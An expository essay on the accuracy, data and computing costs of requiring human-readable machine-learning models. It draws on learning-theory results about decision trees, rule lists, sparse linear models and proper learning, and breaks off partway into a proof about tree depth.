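# The cost of requiring a learned model to be human-readable

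## What does it mean to require a readable model, and what can that cost?

Machine learning fits a model to examples, so nobody has to write the model's rules by hand. A lender might fit one to its records of past loans and use it to predict which new applicants will repay. Sometimes the model is short enough to read, such as four if-then rules that a loan officer could apply on paper. Often it is a neural network that makes each prediction with millions of multiplications, which no loan officer could trace. Such models now inform medical, judicial and financial decisions. One response is to restrict the learning algorithm to readable models, meaning models whose steps from input to prediction a person can follow.

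The interpretability tax is the extra prediction error, training data or computing time that requiring a readable model may bring. The requirement can increase one of these without increasing the others. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it reduces accuracy. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) found the belief in a loss of accuracy "engrained" in the literature, alongside a growing body of work that reports no inherent loss. Their own framework, which rests on a few ideas from learning theory, allows for both findings.

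### Learning from examples

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces those ideas with papayas. Someone wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good, so they taste some. Each tasted papaya is an example, with colour and softness as the input and "tasty" or "not tasty" as the label. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The risk of a model is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same supply. Even the best possible model may have some risk, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different.

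We can't observe the risk directly, but we can measure the proportion of already tasted papayas that a model misclassifies. This is the training error, or empirical risk. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes empirical risk minimisation as a search for a model with the lowest training error among all the models that the algorithm may return. Those models form the hypothesis class. For papayas, it could be the set of all rectangles in the colour-softness plane, with "tasty" inside the rectangle and "not tasty" outside.

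Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. A model that predicts "tasty" only for the exact papayas that tasted good in training has no training error, but it is useless for predicting whether a new papaya is tasty. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the problem is general. For any learning algorithm that gets fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has, with probability at least 1/7, a risk of at least 1/8. A readability requirement therefore adds to the restrictions a learner already has.

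Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given risk ε with a given confidence 1 − δ. For a finite class H that contains a perfect model, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. A model with risk above ε gets m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any such model in H gets all m right is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm), which equals δ when m = ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

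Suppose the inputs are 20 yes-or-no variables and the class consists of all "and" formulas over them. Each variable can appear, appear with a "not", or be absent, which gives about 3.5 billion formulas. For a risk of 5% with 95% confidence, 500 examples are enough. If the class instead contains every possible function of these variables, the sample-size formula gives 14.5 million examples, far more than the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

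Counting models doesn't work when the class is infinite, as it is for rectangles. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Rules of the form "yes if x is below a" shatter any single point, but no such rule labels the smaller of two points "no" and the larger "yes", so their VC dimension is 1. For rectangles in the plane it is 4. They can't shatter five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the fifth.

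For a class of VC dimension d, the sample complexity grows roughly as d/ε when the class contains a perfect model, and as d/ε² when it may not. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters in the model, but a short formula can still require a lot of data to learn. For example, the formula "round 0.5·sin(θx) up to a whole number" has only one adjustable parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite.

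### One function, several forms

Say a lender approves applicants who have a steady income (x1) and either own a home (x2) or have a guarantor (x3). The function is "x1 and either x2 or x3". The table shows it in four forms that recur in research on readable models, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Form | Definition | The lender's function |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Yes-or-no questions, each answer leading to another question or to a prediction at a leaf | x1? If no, 0. If yes, x2? If yes, 1. If no, x3? If yes, 1; if no, 0 |
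| Rule list | If-then rules in order; the first that applies gives the prediction | If not x1, then 0; else if x2, then 1; else if x3, then 1; else 0 |
| Formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) | An "or" of terms, each of them an "and" of variables or negated variables | (x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) |
| Sparse linear model | A weighted sum in which all but a few weights are zero, here with a cut-off | 1 if 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 3, otherwise 0 |

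All four agree on every applicant. So does a lookup table, but it needs over a million rows if the lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each person. A neural network with thousands of weights can also compute the same function. Readability is therefore a property of the representation, not of the function. Dziugaite and colleagues define their hypothesis class as a set of representations, so one way of writing a classifier can count as interpretable while another way of writing the same classifier does not. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) likewise treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, regardless of its parameter values.

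Linear models and trees are readable for different reasons. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, report the philosopher Tim Räz's distinction: a linear model's formula is simple enough to grasp and work with, while a tree divides the inputs into geometrically simple regions. In both cases the reader also has to understand the base features, the simple questions or variables from which the model is made. "Owns a home" is a good base feature, but the brightness of pixel 4,071 is a poor one, and a three-question tree over pixels would be uninformative despite being short. A model can also be too large to read. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which no human can process even though its meaning is perfectly clear.

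### Enforcing readability without defining it

A learning algorithm needs a precise criterion for readability, and researchers have not agreed on one. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on how to organise explanation methods, finds three views of how "interpretable" relates to "explainable". Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explanation, others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but that some interpretable models are not explainable, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, object that existing definitions give no way to test or design a model. They propose four conditions, including that the model must come from a hypothesis class its user can reason about.

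Dziugaite and colleagues avoid the dispute by leaving "interpretable" undefined and modeling the act of enforcing it. Let H be the full hypothesis class, and suppose someone can judge whether each representation in it is interpretable. The interpretable ones form a subset, H′. Learning without the requirement means finding the hypothesis with the lowest training error in H, and adding the requirement limits the search to H′. The difference in risk between the two resulting hypotheses is the interpretability tax in accuracy.

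H′ could be all decision trees up to a certain depth, all neural networks with no hidden layer (which are linear models), or even all image classifiers for which a panel of annotators finds the highlighted image regions sensible. Nobody could write that last set as a formula, but it is still a definite subset of H, which is all that several useful conclusions require. Those conclusions therefore apply to constraints in general and don't identify anything specific to readability. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) applies the same set-based picture to fairness requirements without changing the mathematics.

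In the older terms of learning theory, requiring a readable model makes the learner proper, meaning that it must return a model of a prescribed form. An improper learner may return anything that predicts well. The distinction matters here because a user who requires readability cares about the model's form as well as its predictions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that in most situations users really want good predictions, which would make properness a technicality in those cases.

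Theorists have found that properness can cost something in each of the three currencies:

- In computing time, the standard example is a DNF formula with three terms, which is hard to find in that form and easy to learn in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sums up the exchange as turning "a computational barrier into a statistical cost", since the larger output class may need more examples.
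- In data, *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (2026) proves for certain regression problems that every proper learner needs more examples by a factor of order ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 at ε = 1%.
- In error, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) considers an adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the examples. The class consists of functions that answer "yes" on exactly one of k inputs, about as readable as a model can be, with VC dimension 1. No learner that outputs functions from this class, or mixtures of them, can guarantee an expected error below η, even with unlimited data. Improper learners can.

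The last two are worst-case results that use data distributions theorists designed to be hard. They show that the costs can occur, but not how often.

### Three sources of error

To see how a restriction acts on accuracy, it helps to split the risk of the final model into parts. Call the model in the class with the lowest risk "best", the one with the lowest training error "fitted", and the one that the algorithm actually delivers within its time limit "returned". Writing R for risk,

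R(returned) = R(best) + [R(fitted) − R(best)] + [R(returned) − R(fitted)].

The equation holds because terms cancel. The first term is the approximation error, which more data cannot remove. The second is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a model using a finite sample. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when the search stops before it finds the best fit. If the best small tree for some task has a risk of 8%, the one that best fits the sample has a risk of 11%, and the one the software finds has a risk of 12%, the three errors are 8, 3 and 1 percentage points.

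The three-part version comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* by Bottou and Bousquet, who added the last term because learning theory had seldom accounted for computing time. They subtract from the first term the risk that no model of any kind could avoid, which doesn't affect the comparison between H and H′. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the optimisation error on the training data, so it can never be negative, but the sum becomes an upper bound instead of an equality. They also note that many analyses assume a perfect search. Such analyses cannot detect whether requiring a readable model takes extra computing time.

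Approximation error can't fall under the restriction, because every model in H′ is also in H. Whether it rises depends on which models H′ contains. Fazelpour considers the set of all models in H whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest, which many researchers call the Rashomon set. The restriction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most that margin if the set includes a readable model, and by more if it doesn't. We can't tell from learning theory in advance which case holds. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the theory covers only estimation error, and that judging whether a class is likely to contain good models takes knowledge of the particular problem.

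**Estimation error** usually falls, though the theorem behind this is weaker than it sounds. Write T for training error. The fitted model has a training error no higher than the best model's, so its excess risk R(fitted) − R(best) is at most

[R(fitted) − T(fitted)] + [T(best) − R(best)].

Each bracket is the gap between risk and training error for one model in the class, so the estimation error is at most twice the largest such gap in the class. With m examples, this largest gap is of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension of the class and the confidence term is left out. Shrinking H to a subset H′ cannot increase the largest gap or d, so the guarantee improves or stays the same.

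Requiring a readable model can still increase the estimation error itself. Suppose a class has three models with risks of 0%, 30% and 40%, and only the last two are readable. After 20 examples the perfect model has made no mistakes, and the chance that either of the others has also made none is below one in a thousand. The unrestricted learner therefore almost always picks the perfect model, and its estimation error is close to zero. The restricted learner has to choose between the 30% and 40% models from 20 examples, and if their errors are independent, it picks the worse one about one time in four.

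Dziugaite and colleagues identify the general reason a smaller class can have a worse error bound. Let d measure the richness of the class and m be the number of examples. When the class contains a model with almost no risk, the relevant bound shrinks in proportion to d/m rather than √(d/m). With 10,000 examples and d = 100, that is 0.01. Cutting d to 25 by excluding the near-perfect model gives √(25/10,000) = 0.05, ignoring constants, which is five times worse. When the estimation error does drop by more than the approximation error rises, the readable model is more accurate.

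**Optimisation error** can rise or fall as the class grows. Bottou and Bousquet tabulate how each quantity typically changes with the size of the class, and they leave this entry blank. A smaller class has fewer candidates, but they may be harder to search. The difficulty can also vary within a single class, with no change in VC dimension, as "and" formulas show. When a perfect formula exists, a learner can find one by starting with every variable and its negation and deleting whatever a positive example contradicts, which takes time proportional to the size of the data. When no perfect formula exists, no fast algorithm is sure to find the best one unless P = NP.

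None of this establishes a general law that readable models predict worse. Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof of one, and they blame the vagueness of "interpretable". A more direct reason within the framework is that H′ may contain the best model in H, in which case the approximation error does not change. Any theorem about the cost of readability therefore needs assumptions about the class, the data or the time available.

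### What the framework leaves out

Dziugaite and colleagues call their framework simplified and name several omissions, the first being that people disagree about what they can read. A statistician may be comfortable with a weighted sum that a judge finds opaque. For this reason, Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability only relative to a particular recipient. The framework can partly account for this disagreement by giving each reader a separate set H′. A model that has to satisfy a whole panel must then lie in the overlap of the members' sets, so its approximation error is at least as high as it would be for the most restrictive member alone.

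This approach also labels each model either readable or not, although a tree with six questions is easier to follow than one with sixty. Using a series of nested classes, such as trees up to depth two, three, four and so on, allows for degrees of readability and gives a tax for each class, which can be plotted as a curve. Barbiero and colleagues instead measure how far a model violates each of their conditions. Training can then penalise violations, which encourages readability without guaranteeing it, or the designer can build the conditions into the architecture so that they always hold.

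The framework also leaves out explanations of single predictions. An applicant who has been refused a loan may care only about that refusal. A balanced decision tree with 16,384 leaves is far too large for a person to understand as a whole, but the path for any one applicant has just 14 questions. The framework requires a single judgment of whether the whole tree is readable, and the right answer is not obvious.

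The last omitted condition is that the judgement of what is readable must not depend on the training data, although it may use data held back for the purpose. This condition is possibly the most awkward in practice. Suppose a reader looks at the result of unrestricted learning and declares only that model readable. H′ then contains a single model and has VC dimension 0, so the bound on estimation error is almost zero, but the model overfits exactly as it did before. People do something close to this when they inspect a fitted model and then decide that it makes sense.

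Being able to follow a model also doesn't guarantee that people benefit from it. Grote and Buchholz describe an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants followed a simple model's predictions more easily than a complex one's, but did not make better decisions or correct its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz advise caution with such studies because the participants are typically laypeople who have no real incentives and are new to the model.

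### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Many tools described as interpretability methods put no restriction on the learner. They explain a finished opaque model, for example by building a small decision tree that imitates its outputs or listing the inputs that most influenced a prediction. Fazelpour observes that when such a method works on any model, the question of a trade-off with accuracy does not arise. The lender can keep the most accurate network and add the explanation without losing accuracy.

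The explanation becomes less reliable. A small tree that agrees with the network on 95% of applicants gives a different outcome from the network for one in twenty, and even where the two agree, the network may have reached its answer in another way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that most current methods share this problem because the available evidence about a network does not determine a single explanation, so incompatible explanations can score equally well.

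The boundary between requiring an explanation and restricting the class of models is not perfectly sharp. A regulator who accepts only networks that a sparse linear model can imitate closely is doing both, and Dziugaite and colleagues list this restriction as one possible H′. According to Fazelpour, requiring trustworthy error margins can have a similar effect, because the methods for computing them are better justified for linear models than for deep networks. But when a decision tree or rule list makes the predictions itself, nobody has to check whether a separate explanation is faithful to the model. The lender's three questions are the whole computation, and an applicant who disputes a refusal can go through them one at a time.

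## Does a readable model need more data or less?

Restricting a learner to readable models usually reduces the data it needs, because fewer wrong models can fit the examples by chance. It can also increase the data needed, when the readable form expresses the pattern clumsily. Learning theory has precise results on both effects.

### Counting small trees

As before, when a class H contains a perfect model, a learner needs no more than

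m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples to reach a risk of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Because the size of the class enters through its logarithm, even an enormous class can be cheap to learn.

A decision tree with s leaves over n yes-or-no variables has s − 1 questions. There are fewer than 4^(s−1) ways to arrange the questions, n^(s−1) ways to choose their variables and 2^s ways to label the leaves. So ln|H| is at most (s − 1)·ln(4n) + s·ln 2, which is of order s log n. With 10 leaves, 100 variables and ε = δ = 0.05, ln|H| is at most 60.9 and about 1,280 examples are enough.

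Adding variables has little effect on the number of examples needed, which rises only to about 2,110 with 10,000 variables instead of 100. Adding leaves has a much larger effect. A tree with 1,000 leaves over the original 100 variables needs about 134,000 examples by the same formula. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, reach a similar scaling through the VC dimension, which they put at 2^d(d + ln n) for trees of depth d. A tree of that depth has at most 2^d leaves.

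The learner can also choose which inputs to have labelled. If no path through the decision tree tests the same variable twice and the inputs form a regular grid, the number of labels needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs raised to the power 2d + 2, where d is the depth of the tree. With a million inputs and trees of depth 3, this logarithmic factor alone is about 1.3 billion, more than the number of inputs, so the guarantee is useless at that scale.

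The tree count assumes that the learner finds a tree that fits. Most software instead grows trees greedily, one split at a time. The standard greedy method is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) bounds CART's squared error when only k yes-or-no variables matter. The bound is of order 2^k(k + ln m)/m, where 2^k is the number of leaves needed to separate every combination of those variables. The bound holds under conditions that ensure CART never splits on an irrelevant variable and keeps splitting until the true function is constant in every leaf.

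A readable form can need far less data than another form of the same function. Dziugaite and colleagues apply the finite-class bound to DNF formulas with three terms. Over 20 variables there are at most 3^60 of these, so about 1,380 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. Each formula can be rewritten in a form that is easy to learn, an "and" of up to 64,000 three-part "or" clauses. Counting every subset of those clauses, the same bound gives about 890,000 examples, most of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. However, finding the readable formula may take far more computing time.

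### Where the broader class overtakes

A smaller estimation error helps only if it outweighs the larger approximation error. Suppose that at 200 examples a broad class has an approximation error of 5% and an estimation error of 8%, while a readable class has 8% and 2%. If both estimation errors fall as one over the square root of the sample size, the total errors are:

| Examples | Broad class | Readable class |
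|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 12% |
| 200 | 13% | 10% |
| 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 3,200 | 7% | 8.5% |
| 20,000 | 5.8% | 8.2% |

The readable class is more accurate only with fewer than 800 examples. This crossover point depends heavily on the gap in approximation error. If the readable class had an approximation error of 6.5% instead of 8%, it would be more accurate up to 3,200 examples, and with no gap it would be more accurate at any number of examples.

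A linear model can lose less by ignoring the curved parts of a relationship when the variables are poorly measured. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which the recorded variable has a correlation of 0.5 with the one that drives the outcome, and both are normally distributed. The linear part of the relationship keeps half its size in the recorded data, the quadratic part a quarter and the cubic part an eighth. They also cite an older finding that, with little data, a rule that weights every variable equally can predict better than one with fitted weights.

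*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example with plenty of data. In a trial covering 176,961 households, a retailer had mailed a $10 discount to a randomly chosen group. Zhang used the results to learn a policy for whom to target, restricting it to one sentence with three clauses about past spending. This policy earned 7.5% less profit than the best opaque policy, which used a neural network, and 16% more than sending the discount to everyone. Zhang attributes the shortfall to the fact that the sentence cannot fully capture differences between customers. That is an approximation error, so a larger trial would not remove it. Zhang also proves that fitting the sentence directly to the data is more profitable than fitting the opaque policy first and then simplifying it.

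More data may also fail to help the broad class if conditions change after training. Lin and colleagues compare two models, both free of estimation error, that are trained at one hospital and used at another. The relationship they predict has a linear part that is the same at both hospitals and a nonlinear part that may differ. The flexible model has learned both parts and the linear model only the first. If the nonlinear part has the same shape at the second hospital but only 40% of its strength, the flexible model overshoots by 60% of the original effect, while the linear model misses 40% of it, so their squared errors are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16. The linear model has the smaller error only when less than half of the nonlinear effect carries over. Restricting the model to be linear doesn't protect against changes in the linear part.

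### Fast and slow rates

The crossover table assumes that both estimation errors shrink at the same rate, which can fail when the broad class contains a perfect model and the readable class does not. In the broad class, one mistake rules out a candidate, and a model with a risk of 5% has a 95% chance of making one within 59 examples. Picking the better of two readable models with risks of 30% and 35% takes about 470 examples for 95% confidence, if their errors are independent.

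For the ten-leaf trees, dropping the assumption of a perfect model raises the guaranteed sample size from about 1,280 to about 51,600, because the standard bound becomes 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². The fast rate, at which the error falls as one over the sample size, can also let the broad class overtake the readable class sooner. Suppose the broad class contains a perfect model but has an estimation error of 20% at 200 examples. It would overtake the readable class in the table after about 1,010 examples at the slow rate and about 430 at the fast rate.

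Few real tasks are at either extreme. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives a bound that moves smoothly from the fast rate to the slow one as the error τ of the best model in the class grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimation error is of order √(τd/m) + d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. In the earlier comparison, 10,000 examples gave bounds of 1% for a near-perfect class with d = 100 and 5% for a readable class with d = 25. If the best readable model has an error of 8%, the new bound reduces the 5% to about 1.7%. If that model's error is below 2.25%, the readable class has the better bound.

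These guarantees cover the worst data distribution at each sample size, whereas a lender or a hospital faces a single distribution. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, study how the estimation error falls when the distribution stays fixed and the sample grows. For a finite class of models, the error falls exponentially, whether or not the class contains a perfect model. This is because there is a gap between the best model and the next best, and once the sample is large enough to reveal it, a wrong choice becomes very unlikely. For an infinite class that has finite VC dimension and contains no perfect model, the error falls faster than one over the square root of the sample size, but possibly only slightly faster.

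Ten-leaf trees over yes-or-no variables are a finite class, so they eventually benefit from the exponential rate. So do neural networks of a fixed size with weights stored to a fixed number of digits. The rate therefore doesn't favour readable models as such. When the smallest gap is tiny, it may also start only at sample sizes larger than anyone has.

### Why trees waste data on sums

The strongest result in the other direction is about additive data. In an additive model, each variable contributes an amount to the outcome that doesn't depend on the other variables. House prices would be additive if floor area, age and distance from the centre each raised or lowered the price by an amount that didn't depend on the other two. The model is sparse if only k of the n variables contribute.

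Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, consider trees that split on one variable at a time and predict, in each leaf, the average outcome of the training examples there. CART and most other tree algorithms in practical use work this way. The theorem assumes that one sample determines the splits and a separate one the averages. It also assumes continuous variables and smooth contributions, at least k of which have a slope bounded away from zero over some interval. Under these conditions, the expected squared error of the tree is at least of order

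m^(−2/(k+2)).

The minimax rate, which is the best that any method can guarantee on such data, is far better:

max{k·ln(n/k)/m, k/m^(2/3)}.

With ten relevant variables, the tree's error falls as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. With twenty, halving it takes 2,048 times as much. At the minimax rate, once the second term in that rate dominates, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data, however many variables are relevant. To reach a fixed error with k relevant variables, the best method needs on the order of k^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, while the trees need a number that grows at least exponentially in k.

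The lower bound holds even if someone who already knows the true function chooses the splits, so a better search for the tree would not help. The error comes from predicting with the average of each leaf. Suppose the tree cuts the range of each of the k relevant variables into pieces of width h. Treating the function as constant within a leaf gives a squared error of order h². The tree needs about h^(−k) leaves, so each average comes from few examples, and the resulting noise adds a squared error of order h^(−k)/m. The two errors balance when h^(k+2) is about 1/m, which makes the total squared error of order m^(−2/(k+2)).

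A tree that splits each of ten variables in half has 1,024 leaves. With data on 10,240 houses, each leaf's average comes from about ten houses. A method that assumes the variables have additive effects can estimate the effect of floor area by comparing all 5,120 larger houses with all 5,120 smaller ones. The tree has to estimate that effect separately for every combination of the other nine variables.

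Tan and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 50 variables, of which 10 or 20 mattered. CART's error fell at nearly the predicted rates when they used one sample to choose the splits and another to compute the averages. The rate was similar when they used the same sample for both, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Random forests, which average many different trees and are much harder to read, improved much faster, though still more slowly than the minimax rate.

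Using a tree for readability greatly increases the data needed, but this result applies only to trees. A sum of ten simple curves, one per variable, is also fairly easy to read, and it suits these data. Methods designed for additive data achieve the minimax rate, so the theorem doesn't show that a neural network would do as well. Tan and colleagues suggest letting leaves share information, or combining trees with linear or additive models.

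A tree can represent a sum of yes-or-no variables exactly, but it needs a leaf for every combination of their values. With ten variables, noise then adds at least 512σ²/m to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. A linear model with ten weights and a constant has an error of roughly 11σ²/m. The tree count from the start of this section favours readable trees only when they have few leaves, so it does not favour them for sums like this one.

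Trees can also waste data when the truth is as simple as possible. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studies trees that estimate how much a treatment helps different kinds of people. Even if the treatment helps everyone equally, so that a single leaf would be correct, greedy splitting tends to cut off tiny groups near the edge of the data. The error at the worst point can then shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. The average error can still be small, because few people fall into these groups, but a person who follows a readable tree to a leaf acts on that leaf's estimate. Using separate samples for splits and estimates barely improves the rate. A minimum leaf size can help, but it may increase the approximation error when the effect varies.

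### The cost of returning the prescribed form

A learner that must return a model from the class can need more examples than one that doesn't have to, even when the class contains a perfect model. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) compares proper and improper learners in this setting. The best improper learner takes a majority vote among models from the class and needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. A proper learner needs at most about ln(1/ε) times as many, and for some classes it does need that many.

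The functions that answer "yes" on exactly one input show why a proper learner can need more examples. Suppose there are 101 inputs, the true "yes" input never occurs, and the other 100 are equally likely. A proper learner must output one of these functions, so it must choose an input to answer "yes" on. If it chooses one that occurs, its risk is 1%, and it can rule out such an input only by seeing it. Getting below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 685 examples if any of the 101 inputs could be the true one. An improper learner can answer "no" to everything it has not seen labelled "yes", and so reach the same target with about 300 examples, whatever the distribution.

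Bousquet and colleagues trace the need for extra data to the dual Helly number of the class. This is the smallest number k such that whenever no model in the class fits a set of labelled examples, k or fewer of those examples are enough to prove it. In the example it is 101, because any 100 inputs labelled "no" still leave one that could be the "yes". Adding the constant answer "no" to the class lowers the number to 2 and removes the logarithmic factor. The constant function is as readable as the others, so the extra data was needed because the class happened to leave that function out.

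Several readable classes avoid the logarithmic factor. For "and" formulas, the fast method of deleting every condition that a positive example contradicts is optimal up to a constant factor. The support vector machine, a standard fitting method, matches the improper rate for weighted sums with a cut-off. This result covers sums over all the variables, and a support vector machine need not return a sparse one.

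When no model in the class is perfect, Hanneke and colleagues prove that for some classes every proper learner, meaning one that must output a model from the class, has an estimation error larger by a factor of order √ln(1/τ), where τ is the error rate of the best model in the class. At τ = 1%, this factor is about 2.1 in error, or 4.6 in the number of examples needed. Their improper algorithm avoids the factor for most values of τ, but it outputs a long list of paired models with a rule for resolving disagreements within each pair. They also report that when a perfect model exists, a vote among three models from the class is optimal. A person could still follow a vote among three ten-leaf trees.

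### Formulas composed of other formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a readable formula by combining operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and exponential. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the depth of nesting. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery*, prove a bound on the data requirement that depends on how strongly each operation can magnify a change in its input, rather than on the number of possible formulas. If that factor is at most L and the formula has depth d, the excess risk with m examples is of order L^d/√m, and the number of examples needed to reduce it to ε is of order L^(2d)/ε².

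This shorthand omits a large factor. With six operations that take up to two inputs each, every extra level multiplies the sample size required for the guarantee by 288·L². A bound based on counting formulas can grow more slowly with depth. If each coefficient has a fixed number of digits, the class is finite, and the logarithm of its size only roughly doubles with each level. The rapid growth in the number of formulas mostly makes the search harder.

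Kocabay and colleagues tested the bound by training 400 models on simulated data with one input variable, giving each model the correct depth and set of operations in advance. The predicted term accounted for about 23% of the variation in the gap between test and training error, on a logarithmic scale. With 50 examples, the predicted term was about 8,000 times larger for depth 4 than for depth 1, but the median gap was only about eight times larger, and the depth-4 task also had four times the noise variance.

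## Which functions can a small decision tree imitate?

With unlimited data and computing time, the only error left is the approximation error, which here is the error of the best tree small enough to read. This error depends on how well the function suits the questions the tree may use. Some functions that take one sentence to state need enormous trees.

### Parity and the staircase

The parity function returns "yes" if an odd number of its n binary variables equal 1. In a tree of depth less than n, the path to each leaf skips at least one variable. The inputs that reach that leaf can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the skipped variable. One has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number, so the leaf is wrong on half its inputs whichever label it has. If all inputs are equally likely, the whole tree is therefore wrong exactly half the time. With 20 variables, this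 is true even of a tree of depth 19 with half a million leaves.

When a decision tree imitates the parity function on n binary variables, it does better than a coin toss only at leaves of depth n, each of which holds a single input. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) use this fact in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* to show that a tree with accuracy 1/2 + γ must have size at least γ·2^n. By a direct count, 60% accuracy on 20 variables requires about 210,000 single-input leaves.

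The other example has a sloping boundary. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their outgoings, with both amounts scaled so that applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary is the diagonal, but each question in the tree compares one variable with a fixed number, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It can cut income into m strips of equal width and, in each strip, approve applicants whose outgoings are below the income at the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong on two triangles in each strip, which have legs of length 1/(2m) and a combined area of 1/(4m²). Over m strips the error is 1/(4m), so an error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves. The tree is only six questions deep, with five to find the strip and one about outgoings.

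Adding variables makes the staircase much larger. If income must exceed the average of two kinds of outgoings, the strips become columns over a square grid, and reducing the error to 1% takes 17 × 17 columns and 578 leaves. With nine kinds of outgoings, the same construction takes 8^9 columns and about 268 million leaves. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) uses a similar grid of cubes to bound the approximation error of trees of limited depth.

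A better arrangement of splits could greatly reduce the number of leaves needed, but for additive data, Tan and colleagues' lower bound covers every arrangement and still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a sum of k independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their proof treats a tree with L leaves as a code that compresses each input to log₂ L bits, and information theory limits how accurately so few bits can describe k numbers. By their bound, explaining at least 90% of the sum's variance takes at least 17,000 leaves for ten variables and 290 million for twenty.

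The 50-leaf staircase also relies on applicants being evenly spread. Moshkovitz and colleagues place all the data close to a sloping line, in groups of four points with two on each side. Splits on single variables can separate the groups, but each leaf still gets almost equal numbers of both labels and classifies at most four more than half of its points correctly. With 20,000 such points, a 50-leaf tree is right at most 51% of the time. Adding more points can bring the best possible accuracy of a tree of any fixed size as close to 50% as desired.

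### Three cases

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, classify functions by whether a bound on tree depth can hold for every distribution of inputs. They start from a class H of base features, which are the questions a tree may use, and a function c that the tree has to imitate. The error is the probability that the tree and c disagree. They define two properties:

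- c is approximable by H if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most ε.
- c is interpretable by H if there is a function f such that, for every distribution, a tree of depth at most f(ε) has an error of at most ε once ε is small enough. How small may depend on the distribution. If f works for every distribution and every ε, c is uniformly interpretable.

They prove that exactly one of three cases holds when H has finite VC dimension. They illustrate each case with a disc in the plane.

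| Case | What holds | Disc example |
|---|---|---|
| Not approximable | Under some distribution, no finite tree gets below a certain error | The questions use only vertical lines |
| Approximable but not interpretable | Finite trees reach any error, but no f bounds their depth | The questions use any straight line |
| Uniformly interpretable at constant depth | One depth is enough for every distribution and every ε | The questions use any straight line, and no inputs fall in a ring around the disc |

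Vertical lines can't separate a point inside the disc from a point directly above it that lies outside. With lines in every direction, a tree can divide the plane into small polygons and label each one, but it needs more polygons as the inputs get closer to the circle. If a ring around the disc contains no inputs, a single polygon can contain the disc and stay within the ring's outer edge. When the ring's width is 10% of the disc's radius, eight sides are enough, so the tree needs at most eight questions under any distribution that leaves the ring empty. When the width is 1%, it needs at most 23.

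If each question in the tree tests only one variable, the lender's diagonal is approximable but not interpretable. Whatever size we fix for the tree, data concentrated near the boundary can make it inaccurate.

If any bound f on the necessary depth exists, even one that grows extremely fast as ε shrinks, then a constant bound also exists. So there are only two cases: either a constant bound exists or no bound does. This is surprising because a learner's error can fall at different rates as its sample grows, and one might expect the necessary depth to grow at different rates for different functions as ε shrinks.

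### Why a constant depth is enough

The proof starts from a modest target, such as an error of 40%. Either there is a depth d such that some tree of that depth meets the target under every distribution, with the tree allowed to depend on the distribution, or for every depth there is a distribution under which no tree of that depth meets it.

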